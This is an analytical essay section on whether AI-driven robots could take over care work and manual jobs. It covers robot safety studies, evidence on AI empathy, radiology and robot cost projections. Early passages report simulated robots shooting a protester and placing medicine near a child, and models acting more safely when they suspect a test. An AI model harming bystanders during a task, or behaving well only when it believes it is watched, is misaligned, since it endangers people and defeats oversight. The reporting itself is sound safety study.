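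A model can also cause harm without being told to. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) simulated an armed delivery robot whose only task was to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance. Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. OpenAI made both the worst model in that scene and one of the best, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

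### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

All these researchers were looking for failures. Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed their experiments to bring out failures, and that the rates don't reflect how often failures would happen in the real world. The results therefore don't show that a household robot running Haiku would hand a toddler a knife three times in ten.

The objection is weaker against the difference between text and robot control, because both were tested in the same situations. It still partly applies, because researchers who choose situations where a robot is likely to go wrong will tend to find a large gap. Chang and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from published lists of household hazards, but they too kept only scenes where refusing was the sole safe response. In ordinary work there is often a safe way to do the job. In Alt's tests, providing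 one lowered the rate of unsafe actions with the robot from 40% to 25%.

Some models may also act less safely because they treat what they see as fake. In Chang and colleagues' simulation, models often called the baby a doll until the researchers told them that everything in the images was real. Adding a reminder that the people and animals were living beings cut the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Treating the scenes as fake therefore probably explains some of the harm, but most of it remained after both reminders.

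Sun and colleagues' results on the real robot are better evidence on this point because they nearly matched the simulation results. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) also reports that Astra made the same kinds of mistake with a real arm as in simulation, but Astra attempted each of five tasks only once. Even in tests on real hardware, some of the danger was staged. Popular AI notes that Robocurve's records don't show whether every appliance was switched on or what every container held.

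Models may behave better when they suspect a test, which would make the published rates too low. Alt found that DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the rest. The real rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Limits built into the machine

Industrial robots have safeguards that don't depend on good judgement. A fence keeps people out, and a switch cuts the power when someone opens the gate. Popular AI argues that AI-controlled robots need the same kind of protection, with limits on movement and emergency stops that still work when the model makes the wrong decision.

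Robocurve's own software includes automatic checks that trim a model's commands before the arm moves. These are examples of what Leet and colleagues call "guards" in *Inspect Robots*. A guard can also reject a command and end the trial. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Astra made unsafe movements that damaged the robot and eventually stopped the tests.

Such limits work well against collisions and crushing, where the danger comes from speed or force, but they don't stop a robot from slowly and gently putting medicine beside a child. The models in Chang and colleagues' study did worst on this kind of task, with harm in 61.1% of the trials that involved a risk of poisoning and refusals in only 6.7%. To block that movement, a safeguard would have to identify what was in the bottle and who was in the room.

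Alt suggests software that checks each action against records of what every container holds. This might suit a laboratory, but few people keep such records for their kitchens. In a home, a second AI model could instead check whether each task is safe before the robot starts it. The first column of the table is promising, since models that caused harm had often labelled the same instruction risky when asked. But Chang and colleagues tested this only with hazardous instructions, so a model that labelled every instruction risky would have scored 100%. Users would soon switch off a monitor that flagged harmless tasks such as making tea.

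Lindahl (2025) describes a study that calls for independent safety certification of robots controlled by language models, similar to that in aviation or medicine. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), researchers in Pennsylvania and Oxford argue that efforts to align AI with human values are falling dangerously short in robots.

### The record of driverless taxis

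None of these tests included human participants, so they don't show how much worse the models are than a human worker. Driverless taxis provide much better data for this kind of comparison, because companies must report the taxis' crashes, and the police and insurers have long kept records of human drivers' crashes.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. Over 56.7 million miles, through the end of January 2025, the cars were in 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have been, and in 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

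Waymo was involved in both studies, but the differences are too large to dismiss easily. They don't establish whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of thumb for rare errors in surgery, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be confident of beating that rate. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that beats it may not be safer than a careful driver, and Amodei's "most humans" includes many careful drivers.

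Waymo's record shows that a robot can be safer than people at a dangerous everyday task. But its cars run on a system built for driving, with lidar and years of practice, not on a general model connected to a robot. Driving is also easier to make safe in one respect, because a car should avoid touching anything and can usually stop safely when it is unsure. A robot nurse has to touch the patient, and stopping halfway through a lift would leave the patient hanging in a sling.

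A fleet of such robots could build up a safety record fairly quickly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one lift in 10,000 causes a serious injury, a hospital would need about 30,000 lifts with no serious injuries. A ward with 50 lifts a day would reach that number in 600 days, and 100 such wards would reach it in six days. Waymo kept human drivers ready to take the wheel for years before it removed them, and hospitals would presumably want a nurse beside each robot for at least the first 30,000 lifts.

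## Whether AI could be better at the human touch

"The human touch" can mean the skill of reading and comforting people, physical care such as washing and lifting, or the value of having a person do it. A machine that was excellent at comforting people could still be useless at washing them. A nurse who stood beside a robot during its first 30,000 lifts to guard against accidents would also provide all three, by noticing that a patient was frightened and saying something calming, steadying the patient's shoulder, and being another person in the room.

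Amodei did not separate these meanings. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says there is "always going to be some human-centric element" that matters, and a few minutes later that AI may be better than most humans at the human touch. These remarks are hard to reconcile if both are about skill, but they are consistent if AI becomes better than humans at comforting people and people still want some things from a person.

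### Reading and comforting people

Amodei gave Kamath an example of how well a model can read someone. One of his co-founders had given Claude a diary and asked for comments. Claude suggested other fears the co-founder might have but hadn't written down, and was mostly right. Amodei added that something that knows a person this well could also exploit them.

Controlled studies are better evidence, and they mostly favour AI when the comfort is in writing. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, found that AI got significantly higher ratings for empathy in 13 of them. The pooled advantage was about two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average chatbot reply scored higher than about four in five replies from health professionals, which would meet Amodei's standard of "most humans". But the studies used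 text, which leaves out tone of voice and facial expression, and the ratings came from proxies rather than the patients themselves.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested separately how a reply's wording and its supposed author affect how empathetic it seems. They took 65 medical questions posted on Reddit, each with one reply from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants the truth about who had written the reply and misled the others.

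| Actual author | Participants believed a doctor wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's words added about one point, while believing a human wrote them added about 0.3. With honest labels, the chatbot still scored higher, at 3.30 to 2.58. However, coders who didn't know who wrote each reply rated the doctors' replies as much more rushed. These doctors were writing on a web forum, and the chatbot might not outperform a doctor who has twenty minutes to spare.

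People who are good at comforting others come much closer to matching AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether to receive a reply from a human or from ChatGPT, then rate it. When undergraduates had written the human replies, ChatGPT's scored about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to about 0.2 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose replies had earned high ratings. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who avoided AI contributed few ratings of it.

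AI therefore seems to be better than most people at writing a short, comforting message, and about as good as people who do it well. It is less clear whether the effect lasts. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that raters preferred three models' replies to those of people with a psychology background, but that the models' replies followed a template. People who find such replies comforting at first may become irritated as the template repeats.

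Live conversation is a harder test. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with a model (GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6) or another participant. On nearly every measure, AI outscored the human listeners only among people who had said they preferred AI. An automated check found the AI's replies equally empathetic whichever preference people had stated, so the difference apparently came from how people received them.

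Results on loneliness are mixed. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes one study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. In another, daily texting with a human peer helped more, although those pairs had first met briefly in person. Most participants in such experiments aren't in a crisis, and *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) cautions that people in acute need, such as palliative care patients, might be more reluctant to accept artificial empathy.

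### Washing and lifting

Skill at building robots matters most for physical care, which is also where machines are furthest behind. Most care machines do one job. Hoists and powered standing aids take a patient's weight while a carer guides the movement. Robotic arms feed people who can't use their hands. Paro, a robotic seal from Japan, moves and makes sounds when people with dementia stroke it. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN demonstrated Robear, a robot that could lift a person out of bed, but it remained a prototype. None of these machines can wash, dress and move a frail person without a carer.

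A person's body is much harder to handle than the bowls and blocks that Astra and Claude can now move. Someone washing a patient has to keep a light, steady pressure on wet skin, support an arm that may be stiff or painful, and stop if the patient winces. The patient may also pull away.

AI could take over talking to patients well before it could take over washing them. A model might explain each step and calm the patient while a carer operated the hoist. That would automate part of what a good nurse does and leave the physical work to a person, roughly the reverse of what people used to expect from robots.

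Shi and colleagues' experiments give some support to the idea that embarrassed patients would rather have a machine wash them. People who chose to talk to an AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a human. But these conversations were about feelings, so they are only weak evidence about intimate care.

### Whether it has to be a person

Even if a robot could do all of a good nurse's work equally well, it arguably couldn't replace the nurse. Part of what patients want is for another person to care what happens to them. Better skills could help a robot copy what that person says and does, but they wouldn't make it a person.

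Wenger and colleagues set out one version of this argument, which holds that AI has no emotional experience, so it can't share anyone's feelings or really want to relieve their suffering. On this view its empathy is fake, and some critics call it deceptive. Others reply that what matters is whether the recipient feels cared for. AI doesn't get tired of listening, and it is available at any hour.

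Amodei might reject the premise about experience. He told Kamath he suspected that models would eventually be conscious "under most definitions that we would endorse". If he is right, a future model's sympathy might be real. But the model would still not be human, and someone who wanted company from a fellow human who will also grow old and die would have the same reason to refuse it.

Experiments show that many people value a human source for its own sake. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Knowing that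 a machine wrote the reply presumably matters less for practical advice.

In the same studies, participants also thought less of replies they suspected a human had used AI to write. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, says in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". If so, AI could make a kind email from a friend less valuable, even if it never replaces the friend. A visit would keep its value for longer, because no robot can yet pass for a person.

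The preference for humans may not last, though. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (They could choose both.) Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither figure changed much. Nobody knows whether the shift toward AI would continue for years or level off.

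Preferences also depend on which human is available. In Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, 63% to 76% of people chose AI over a stranger. In the month-long trial, "a human" could mean a friend or a therapist, and at the start far more people chose a human than AI. A lonely person with nobody to call is probably closer to choosing between AI and a stranger.

Price matters too. In three of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time when both replies were free and immediate. That is a fairly mild preference, though The Jerusalem Post's *Study: Even when responses are identical, people prefer human empathy over AI* reports that Rubin and colleagues' participants would wait days for a human reply rather than get an instant one from a chatbot. Suppose a human companion costs $30 an hour and a machine costs $2. Someone who would pay at most $10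 extra for a human will choose the machine. But AI could also increase demand for human company if it makes most other things cheaper, because people will have more money left to spend on it.

### The radiologists

Amodei's main example of lasting demand for people was radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously surpass them within five years. Amodei told Kamath that AI had become better at reading scans, but that the number of radiologists hadn't fallen, because they now walk patients through the scan and talk to them.

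Amodei's comments about radiology annoyed radiologists. In Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*, the neuroradiologist Ben White objects to Amodei's use of the past tense, writing in March 2026 that the most technical part of the job "hasn't meaningfully changed". According to the same article, Hinton has since conceded he may have spoken too broadly and says he meant only image analysis.

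Amodei's claim about accuracy holds on many tests but much less in hospitals. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that models have outperformed radiologists on benchmarks since 2017, when one called CheXNet beat a panel of them at detecting pneumonia. But a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Most models also answer just one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

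Mousa wrote in September 2025, and the second problem is already shrinking. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies from ordinary care. It interprets a whole examination, writes the report, answers questions about it and compares it with earlier scans. It outperformed general and specialised medical models at diagnosis, but that comparison was between AI models and doesn't show that the best of them is better than a radiologist on a normal working day.

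A more accurate model doesn't always save a radiologist time or improve the diagnosis. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow the work down, because someone has to check which of its findings are real. Mousa cites a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, in which clinics that adopted the detection software of the time did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Today's models are far better, but doctors can still trust them too much or waste time on false alarms.

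The law also keeps doctors in the job. The American College of Radiology's *PFCC AI Patient Handout* states that US regulators have authorised no device to interpret radiology images without a doctor. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks regulation is the main obstacle. *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge.

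Amodei was right that the number of radiologists hasn't fallen. According to Mousa, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average pay had risen by 48% in ten years to $520,000. In November 2026, Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* reported that radiologists were still in short supply, which was leading hospitals to buy AI for extra capacity rather than to replace them.

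His explanation for this is the weakest part of the example. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and most of the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. They spoke to patients only occasionally. Watts, writing for a medical imaging trade site, puts interpretation at about 67%. Many radiologists now work remotely and never meet a patient. Rhett Smith, who does this in Utah, says in Rad AI's *What Radiologists Wish More People Understood About The Profession* that the hardest part of the job has been missing out on patients' progress. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that the share of radiologists who did no interventional work, which means treating patients with the help of live images, rose from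 a third in 2008 to half in 2023.

If AI took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many scans if interpretation takes 36% of their time (1/0.64), and three times as many if it takes 67% (1/0.33). The number of scans would have to grow by the same factor to keep every radiologist busy. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read scans faster, and American use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Another rise of that size would be just enough if the 36% figure is right, but far too little if the 67% figure is.

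Radiology supports the idea that a profession can thrive for years after AI beats its members on benchmarks. It is very weak evidence about the human touch, because radiologists have kept their jobs mainly by continuing to read scans, in growing numbers, under rules that require a doctor. Nursing and counselling would be better examples of jobs that people keep because patients want a human.

### What could be tested

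Researchers could test the claim about comforting skill much more rigorously by comparing how AI and the median nurse or counsellor comfort patients who have just received bad news, in speech as well as in writing. As well as collecting ratings of empathy, they would need to measure whether patients were less anxious a week later, understood their treatment and kept to it. AI would have a reasonable chance of doing better with many patients, judging by the evidence from written replies. For physical care, hospitals could compare robots and human carers on falls, skin injuries, pain and time taken, and at present the robots would do much worse.

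The value of human presence depends on the people being served, so no test of a machine could settle it. Researchers can only observe what people choose when they know whether a human or a machine is helping them, have some experience of both, and have to pay any difference in price. The 2023 survey of AI researchers left out such preferences, but Amodei included the human touch, so part of his prediction is about what people will want. That part could come true without further progress in AI if patients got used to machines, or it could stay false however capable machines became.

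## Whether capable robots would be cheap enough to do the work

Hospitals would keep hiring people if robot carers cost five times as much, even if patients came to like the robots. High costs wouldn't make Amodei's prediction false, but they matter because he made it while answering a question about jobs, and employers compare costs when deciding whether to use robots or hire people.

### Which tasks robots can do, and where

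The most detailed estimate comes from Amodei's own company. For *What work can robots do?*, which came out on 30 September 2026, Anthropic had Claude rate about 19,000 tasks in some 900 American occupations. Each task got one of four ratings:

- No existing robot can do it.
- Robots can do it only in a place built for them, such as an assembly line.
- Robots can do it in a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse.
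- Robots can do it in an unpredictable place, such as a street.

The researchers then weighted the tasks by how long they take and how many people do them, as the Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, explains. Physical tasks take up 46% of American working time, and robots can do 74% of that in at least one kind of place. This is where the figure of 34% of all working hours comes from. About two thirds of those hours are in spaces built for robots, according to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*. Together these figures give a rough breakdown:

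| Kind of work | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Not physical | 54% |
| Physical, and robots can do it only in places built for them | about 23% |
| Physical, and robots can do it in more ordinary places | about 11% |
| Physical, and no robot can do it | about 12% |

So robots can do only about a quarter of physical work without a workplace designed around them. That figure is more relevant to Amodei's prediction than the 74%, since most people don't work in places designed for robots.

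Robots can do 97% of the work in packing jobs and much of the work in driving and warehouse jobs. Workers in jobs highly exposed to robots are more likely than others to be male, less educated and poorly paid.

### What the work costs

Anthropic estimated the yearly cost of having robots do as much work as one person. The estimate includes buying and installing the robots, repairs, electricity and human supervision, according to the Japanese technology writer 中村 (2026) in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*. By this estimate, robots are cheaper than people for tasks that fill 0.3% of working time, less than a hundredth of the work robots can do.

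Welding shows why the two figures differ so much. A robot with cameras can make a good weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts into line, climbs ladders and inspects the result. 최 reports that automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots already compete on cost, because they can do nearly all of it.

These are estimates, not measurements from workplaces. Claude supplied the ability ratings and helped estimate how long tasks take and what the robots would cost. Anthropic sometimes inferred that a robot could do a task because one had done something similar. Having 19,000 tasks would tend to cancel out random mistakes but not a bias shared across them. Much of the writing about robots comes from the companies that sell them, so a model trained on it could easily overestimate what robots can do.

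The 0.3% is also sensitive to errors in the cost estimates. If robots became 20% cheaper, the share would rise to 0.8%, so an error of that size would nearly triple the figure. But even at 0.8%, people would still be cheaper for nearly all physical work.

Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs rated as more exposed to robots. This suggests that the ratings have some validity, although many of these jobs also faced foreign competition, so robots may not have caused all of the decline.

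### Forty years, or five and a half

Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, by about 3% a year, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10% of work. For that, the cost has to fall by about 70%. The time this takes depends heavily on the annual rate:

| Annual fall in cost | Years until cost is 30% of today's | Roughly when |
|---|---|---|
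| 3% | 39.5 | 2066 |
| 5% | 23.5 | 2050 |
| 8% | 14.4 | 2041 |
| 12% | 9.4 | 2036 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 2032 |

In the fastest scenario Anthropic modelled, costs fall up to four times as fast as in the past, and robots reach the 10% mark around 2040. The average fall in costs is about 8% a year.

If the cost of robots fell by 70%, they would become competitive for work where they now cost up to 3.3 times as much as a person. If they would still be cheaper for only 10% of work after that fall, they must now cost more than 3.3 times as much as people for most of the 34% of work they can do. For the welder's whole job, where they cost five times as much as a person, the cost would have to fall by 80%. That would take 53 years if costs fell by 3% a year, and a little over seven years if they fell by 20% a year.

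The calculation holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. If, after inflation, wages rose by 1.5% a year and robots became 3% cheaper each year, the 40 years would shrink to about 27. But if AI put many office workers out of a job and they competed for manual work, wages for that work would fall, and robots would have to become even cheaper to compete.

Like the trend in what robots can do, the price trend doesn't refute Amodei if AI can break it. AI could do so even if the machines themselves stayed at the same price. As Palihapitiya points out, Anthropic measures cost per unit of work, so a robot becomes cheaper if it works faster or needs less help. Here is a made-up example of a robot that costs $60,000 and lasts for 12,000 working hours:

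| | With today's AI | With better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, per hour | $5 | $5 |
| Repairs and electricity, per hour | $3 | $3 |
| Supervisor on $28 an hour | $7 (watching 4 robots) | $1 (watching 28 robots) |
| Total per hour | $15 | $9 |
| Speed compared with a person | half | the same |
| Cost of one person-hour of work | $30 | $9 |

The cost of the work falls by 70%, the amount Anthropic says is necessary, without any improvement in the robot's body. Recent progress supports this part of Amodei's argument best, because general AI models have improved at controlling robots much faster than motors have improved.

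The example leaves out the cost of running the AI, which is currently high. At the speed and price that Leet and colleagues measured, the fastest version of GPT-6 Astra would cost roughly $245 an hour, not counting the robot. Even the cheapest model cost 38 cents a step, while a person earning $20 an hour who takes five seconds over the same step costs about three cents. But two more sixfold falls in cost, like the one in those tests, would bring the model's price down to about one cent a step.

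An unreliable robot also costs more to use, because somebody has to finish what it can't. The humanoid maker Figure says that training on video of people raised the share of tasks its robot fully completed from 9% to 56% in 30 homes new to the robot. This large improvement is some evidence against Brooks's doubts about learning from video. But a robot that leaves 44% of its tasks unfinished still saves its owner little work.

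A 20% annual fall in cost for five or six years therefore seems possible for tasks where most of the cost comes from supervision and the robot's slowness. It seems much less likely for heavy or delicate work where most of the cost comes from the machine and its repairs, because AI has not yet designed a cheaper motor or a durable robotic hand.

### How many robots companies can make

On 21 October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at that rate, the line would match 2025 worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in under three days.

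Tesla is a long way from making humanoids at the rate the line is designed for. At that rate, the line would need about twice as many precision gears as Denain and Rivière think the world's factories can now supply for humanoids, so Tesla would have to build up its suppliers along with its own factory.

Larger volumes should bring prices down. For many manufactured goods, the cost falls by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. If that figure is 20% for humanoids, cutting their cost by 70% would take about 5.4 doublings, or a 42-fold increase in the total. Starting from the roughly 16,000 that manufacturers made in 2025, the total would have to reach around 670,000. The Fremont line at full speed would produce that many in about eight months.

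This could be why the past is a poor guide to the cost of humanoids. Factories have used robot arms for decades, so the total number of arms takes years to double, while the number of humanoids could double several times before 2030. But many of a humanoid's parts, such as its batteries and cameras, are already mass-produced for other uses and have less room to fall in price. Wright's law also doesn't apply to wages, so a robot that needs constant human supervision would stay expensive however many Tesla made.

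The number of robots also limits how much work they can do. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 10% of its working time equals the work of about 16 million people. Doing that work would take more than five million robots, if each worked at human speed for 6,000 hours a year, about three times as long as a person. Tesla would need over five years to build that many at a million a year. At the worldwide output that Denain and Rivière think achievable by the end of 2030, it would take only a few years from then. So manufacturing could delay the effect on jobs, but probably not for decades once robots were worth buying.

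Investors put a record $33 billion into robotics start-ups in the first half of 2026. Some of the money is going to companies that reject humanoids for most work. Travis Kalanick, whose industrial AI company Atoms raised $1.7 billion, thinks humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments" and that industry needs machines built for one job.

Sales so far support Kalanick's view. Symbotic's warehouse systems brought in about $2.8 billion in the year to September. Intuitive, which makes surgical robots, brought in about $10 billion last year, but surgeons steer its machines.

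### Comparative advantage

Even if robots became better than people at every physical task, people could still have useful work to do because of what economists call comparative advantage.

Imagine a robot that can pack 40 boxes or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person who can pack 10 boxes or cook 10 meals. The robot is better at both. But every meal that the robot cooks uses time in which it could have packed two boxes, while every meal that the person cooks uses time in which they could have packed only one. A company with one robot and one worker needs 80 meals in an eight-hour day:

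| Arrangement | Meals | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The person cooks all day and the robot packs | 80 | 320 |
| The robot cooks for four hours, then packs, and the person packs all day | 80 | 240 |

The company packs 80 more boxes by having the worker cook, even though the robot cooks faster. The worker is useful because the robot's time is scarce and best used for packing.

The example doesn't show how well the job pays. If the company can rent as many robots as it likes for $4 an hour, it has no reason to reserve the first robot's time for other work. If a robot does a task equally well and at the same speed for $4 an hour, a person's pay for that task can't stay far above $4 an hour. In this example the robot cooks twice as fast, so an hour of the person's cooking is worth only about $2. The person can't live on that, even with a comparative advantage in cooking.

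An hour's pay of $2 would buy more of some things than it does today. If a robot costs $4 an hour and packs 40 boxes an hour, packing costs ten cents a box, so an hour's pay covers the packing of 20 boxes. Other things robots make would become cheap too, but rent might not, because robots can't produce more land in the middle of a city. Whether people end up better off would depend on how much of their spending goes on things robots can't make, and on whether they own any of the robots.

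Human wages can also stay above the cost of a robot for some time. While robots are scarce, their owners can charge nearly as much as a human worker would, even if the machines cost little to run. The law may require a person to do the work, as it does in radiology, and some customers will pay extra for a human.

Jobs that support the robots may pay better. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) write in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that, according to earlier research on technological change, the tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value. Amazon, for example, says that its next generation of robotic warehouse needs 30% more people in some roles. A welder could gain from a cheap robot that only welds if the rest of the job, such as climbing the ladder, still needed a person, but could lose badly if the robot did that too.

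### Doing the last 5%

Amodei gave Kamath a more optimistic reason to expect people to stay valuable, which was that someone who does only the last 5% of a task becomes 20 times as productive.

The gain is that large only if the AI's share takes none of the person's time. Someone who used to spend 20 hours on a report would then spend one. But people usually have to check the AI's work. If checking takes ten minutes for each of the 19 hours of work the AI took over, the report takes the person a little over four hours, which makes them about 4.8 times as productive.

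Surveys fit the lower figure better. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports how much time people say AI saves them on tasks it is well suited to. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Some of them may save far more than three quarters of the time, but these are people's own estimates for the tasks where AI helps most.

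Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that output per person rose as employees adopted AI agents. By August, the agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention then became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have started building tools to keep track of it.

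Amodei's 20-fold gain is better described as leverage than as comparative advantage. The person in his example does a part of the job that the AI can't do, or can't yet do well enough, and the AI multiplies the effect of their effort. The cook in the earlier example does something the robot could do better, and has work only because the robot is busy. Leverage can make people very well paid, because the job can't be finished without them. Once AI learns to do the last 5%, that leverage disappears and people have only comparative advantage.

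Leverage may not protect everyone in a profession, even while it lasts. If each worker can do 20 times as much and customers want only five times as much, three quarters of the workers have nothing to do. The benefits may also go mostly to people who already know the job. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, and that its hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy.

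Physical jobs offer less leverage of this kind. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, expects software to take over tradespeople's paperwork and planning long before robots do the manual part. If a plumber spends 30% of the week on quotes, invoices and ordering parts, handing all of it to AI would make the plumber about 1.4 times as productive. A gain that modest is unlikely to put most plumbers out of work, as a 20-fold gain might.

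### Amodei's career advice

Amodei advised young Indians to choose work with people or in the physical world. He didn't put a time limit on that advice, but it is compatible with his prediction only if it has one.

Amodei's advice is reasonable for now, though "the physical world" is too broad a category. Anthropic estimates that robots or language models can do about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time. The remaining tasks are either highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots don't yet have, which is close to what Amodei recommended. But packing and taxi driving are also physical work, and they are among the jobs most exposed to robots. Nursing and general repair are much safer choices for a young person.

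Nordqvist reports that official US projections show growing demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks through 2035. Such forecasts rely largely on past patterns, so they would probably miss a sudden improvement in robots.

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, gives a different reason to prefer hands-on work. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal growth rate. In the scenarios where growth is faster than ever before, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects get worse, although society as a whole becomes far richer. Those workers would then have a strong reason to retrain as electricians or carers, which could push down pay in those jobs before any robots arrived.

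Amodei's remarks to Patel imply a revolution in robotics within about five years. In Anthropic's fastest scenario, robots become cheaper than people for a tenth of work in 14 years. On the past trend, that would take about 40 years. Even if Amodei is right about ability, companies would have to build the robots, cut their cost and persuade customers to use them. Cheap software also takes time to spread. Bick and colleagues found that in most of the occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it.

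The advice therefore seems sound for about the next ten years, and plausible for fifteen in jobs that need dexterity in unpredictable places. It can't hold for a 45-year career unless the prediction is wrong or robots stay expensive. People who choose work that others want a human to do may have longer, since cheaper machines don't remove that preference, although they do make hiring a human relatively more expensive.

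The period is probably longer in India than in the United States, the only country that Anthropic studied. A robot that does an hour's work for $9 would save money in Ohio, but many manual workers in India earn well under $4 an hour. Repairs and supervision would also cost less in India, but the machine would cost about the same. Low wages protect a plumber in Bangalore better than a worker who sews shirts for export, because the shirts also compete with shirts made by robots abroad.
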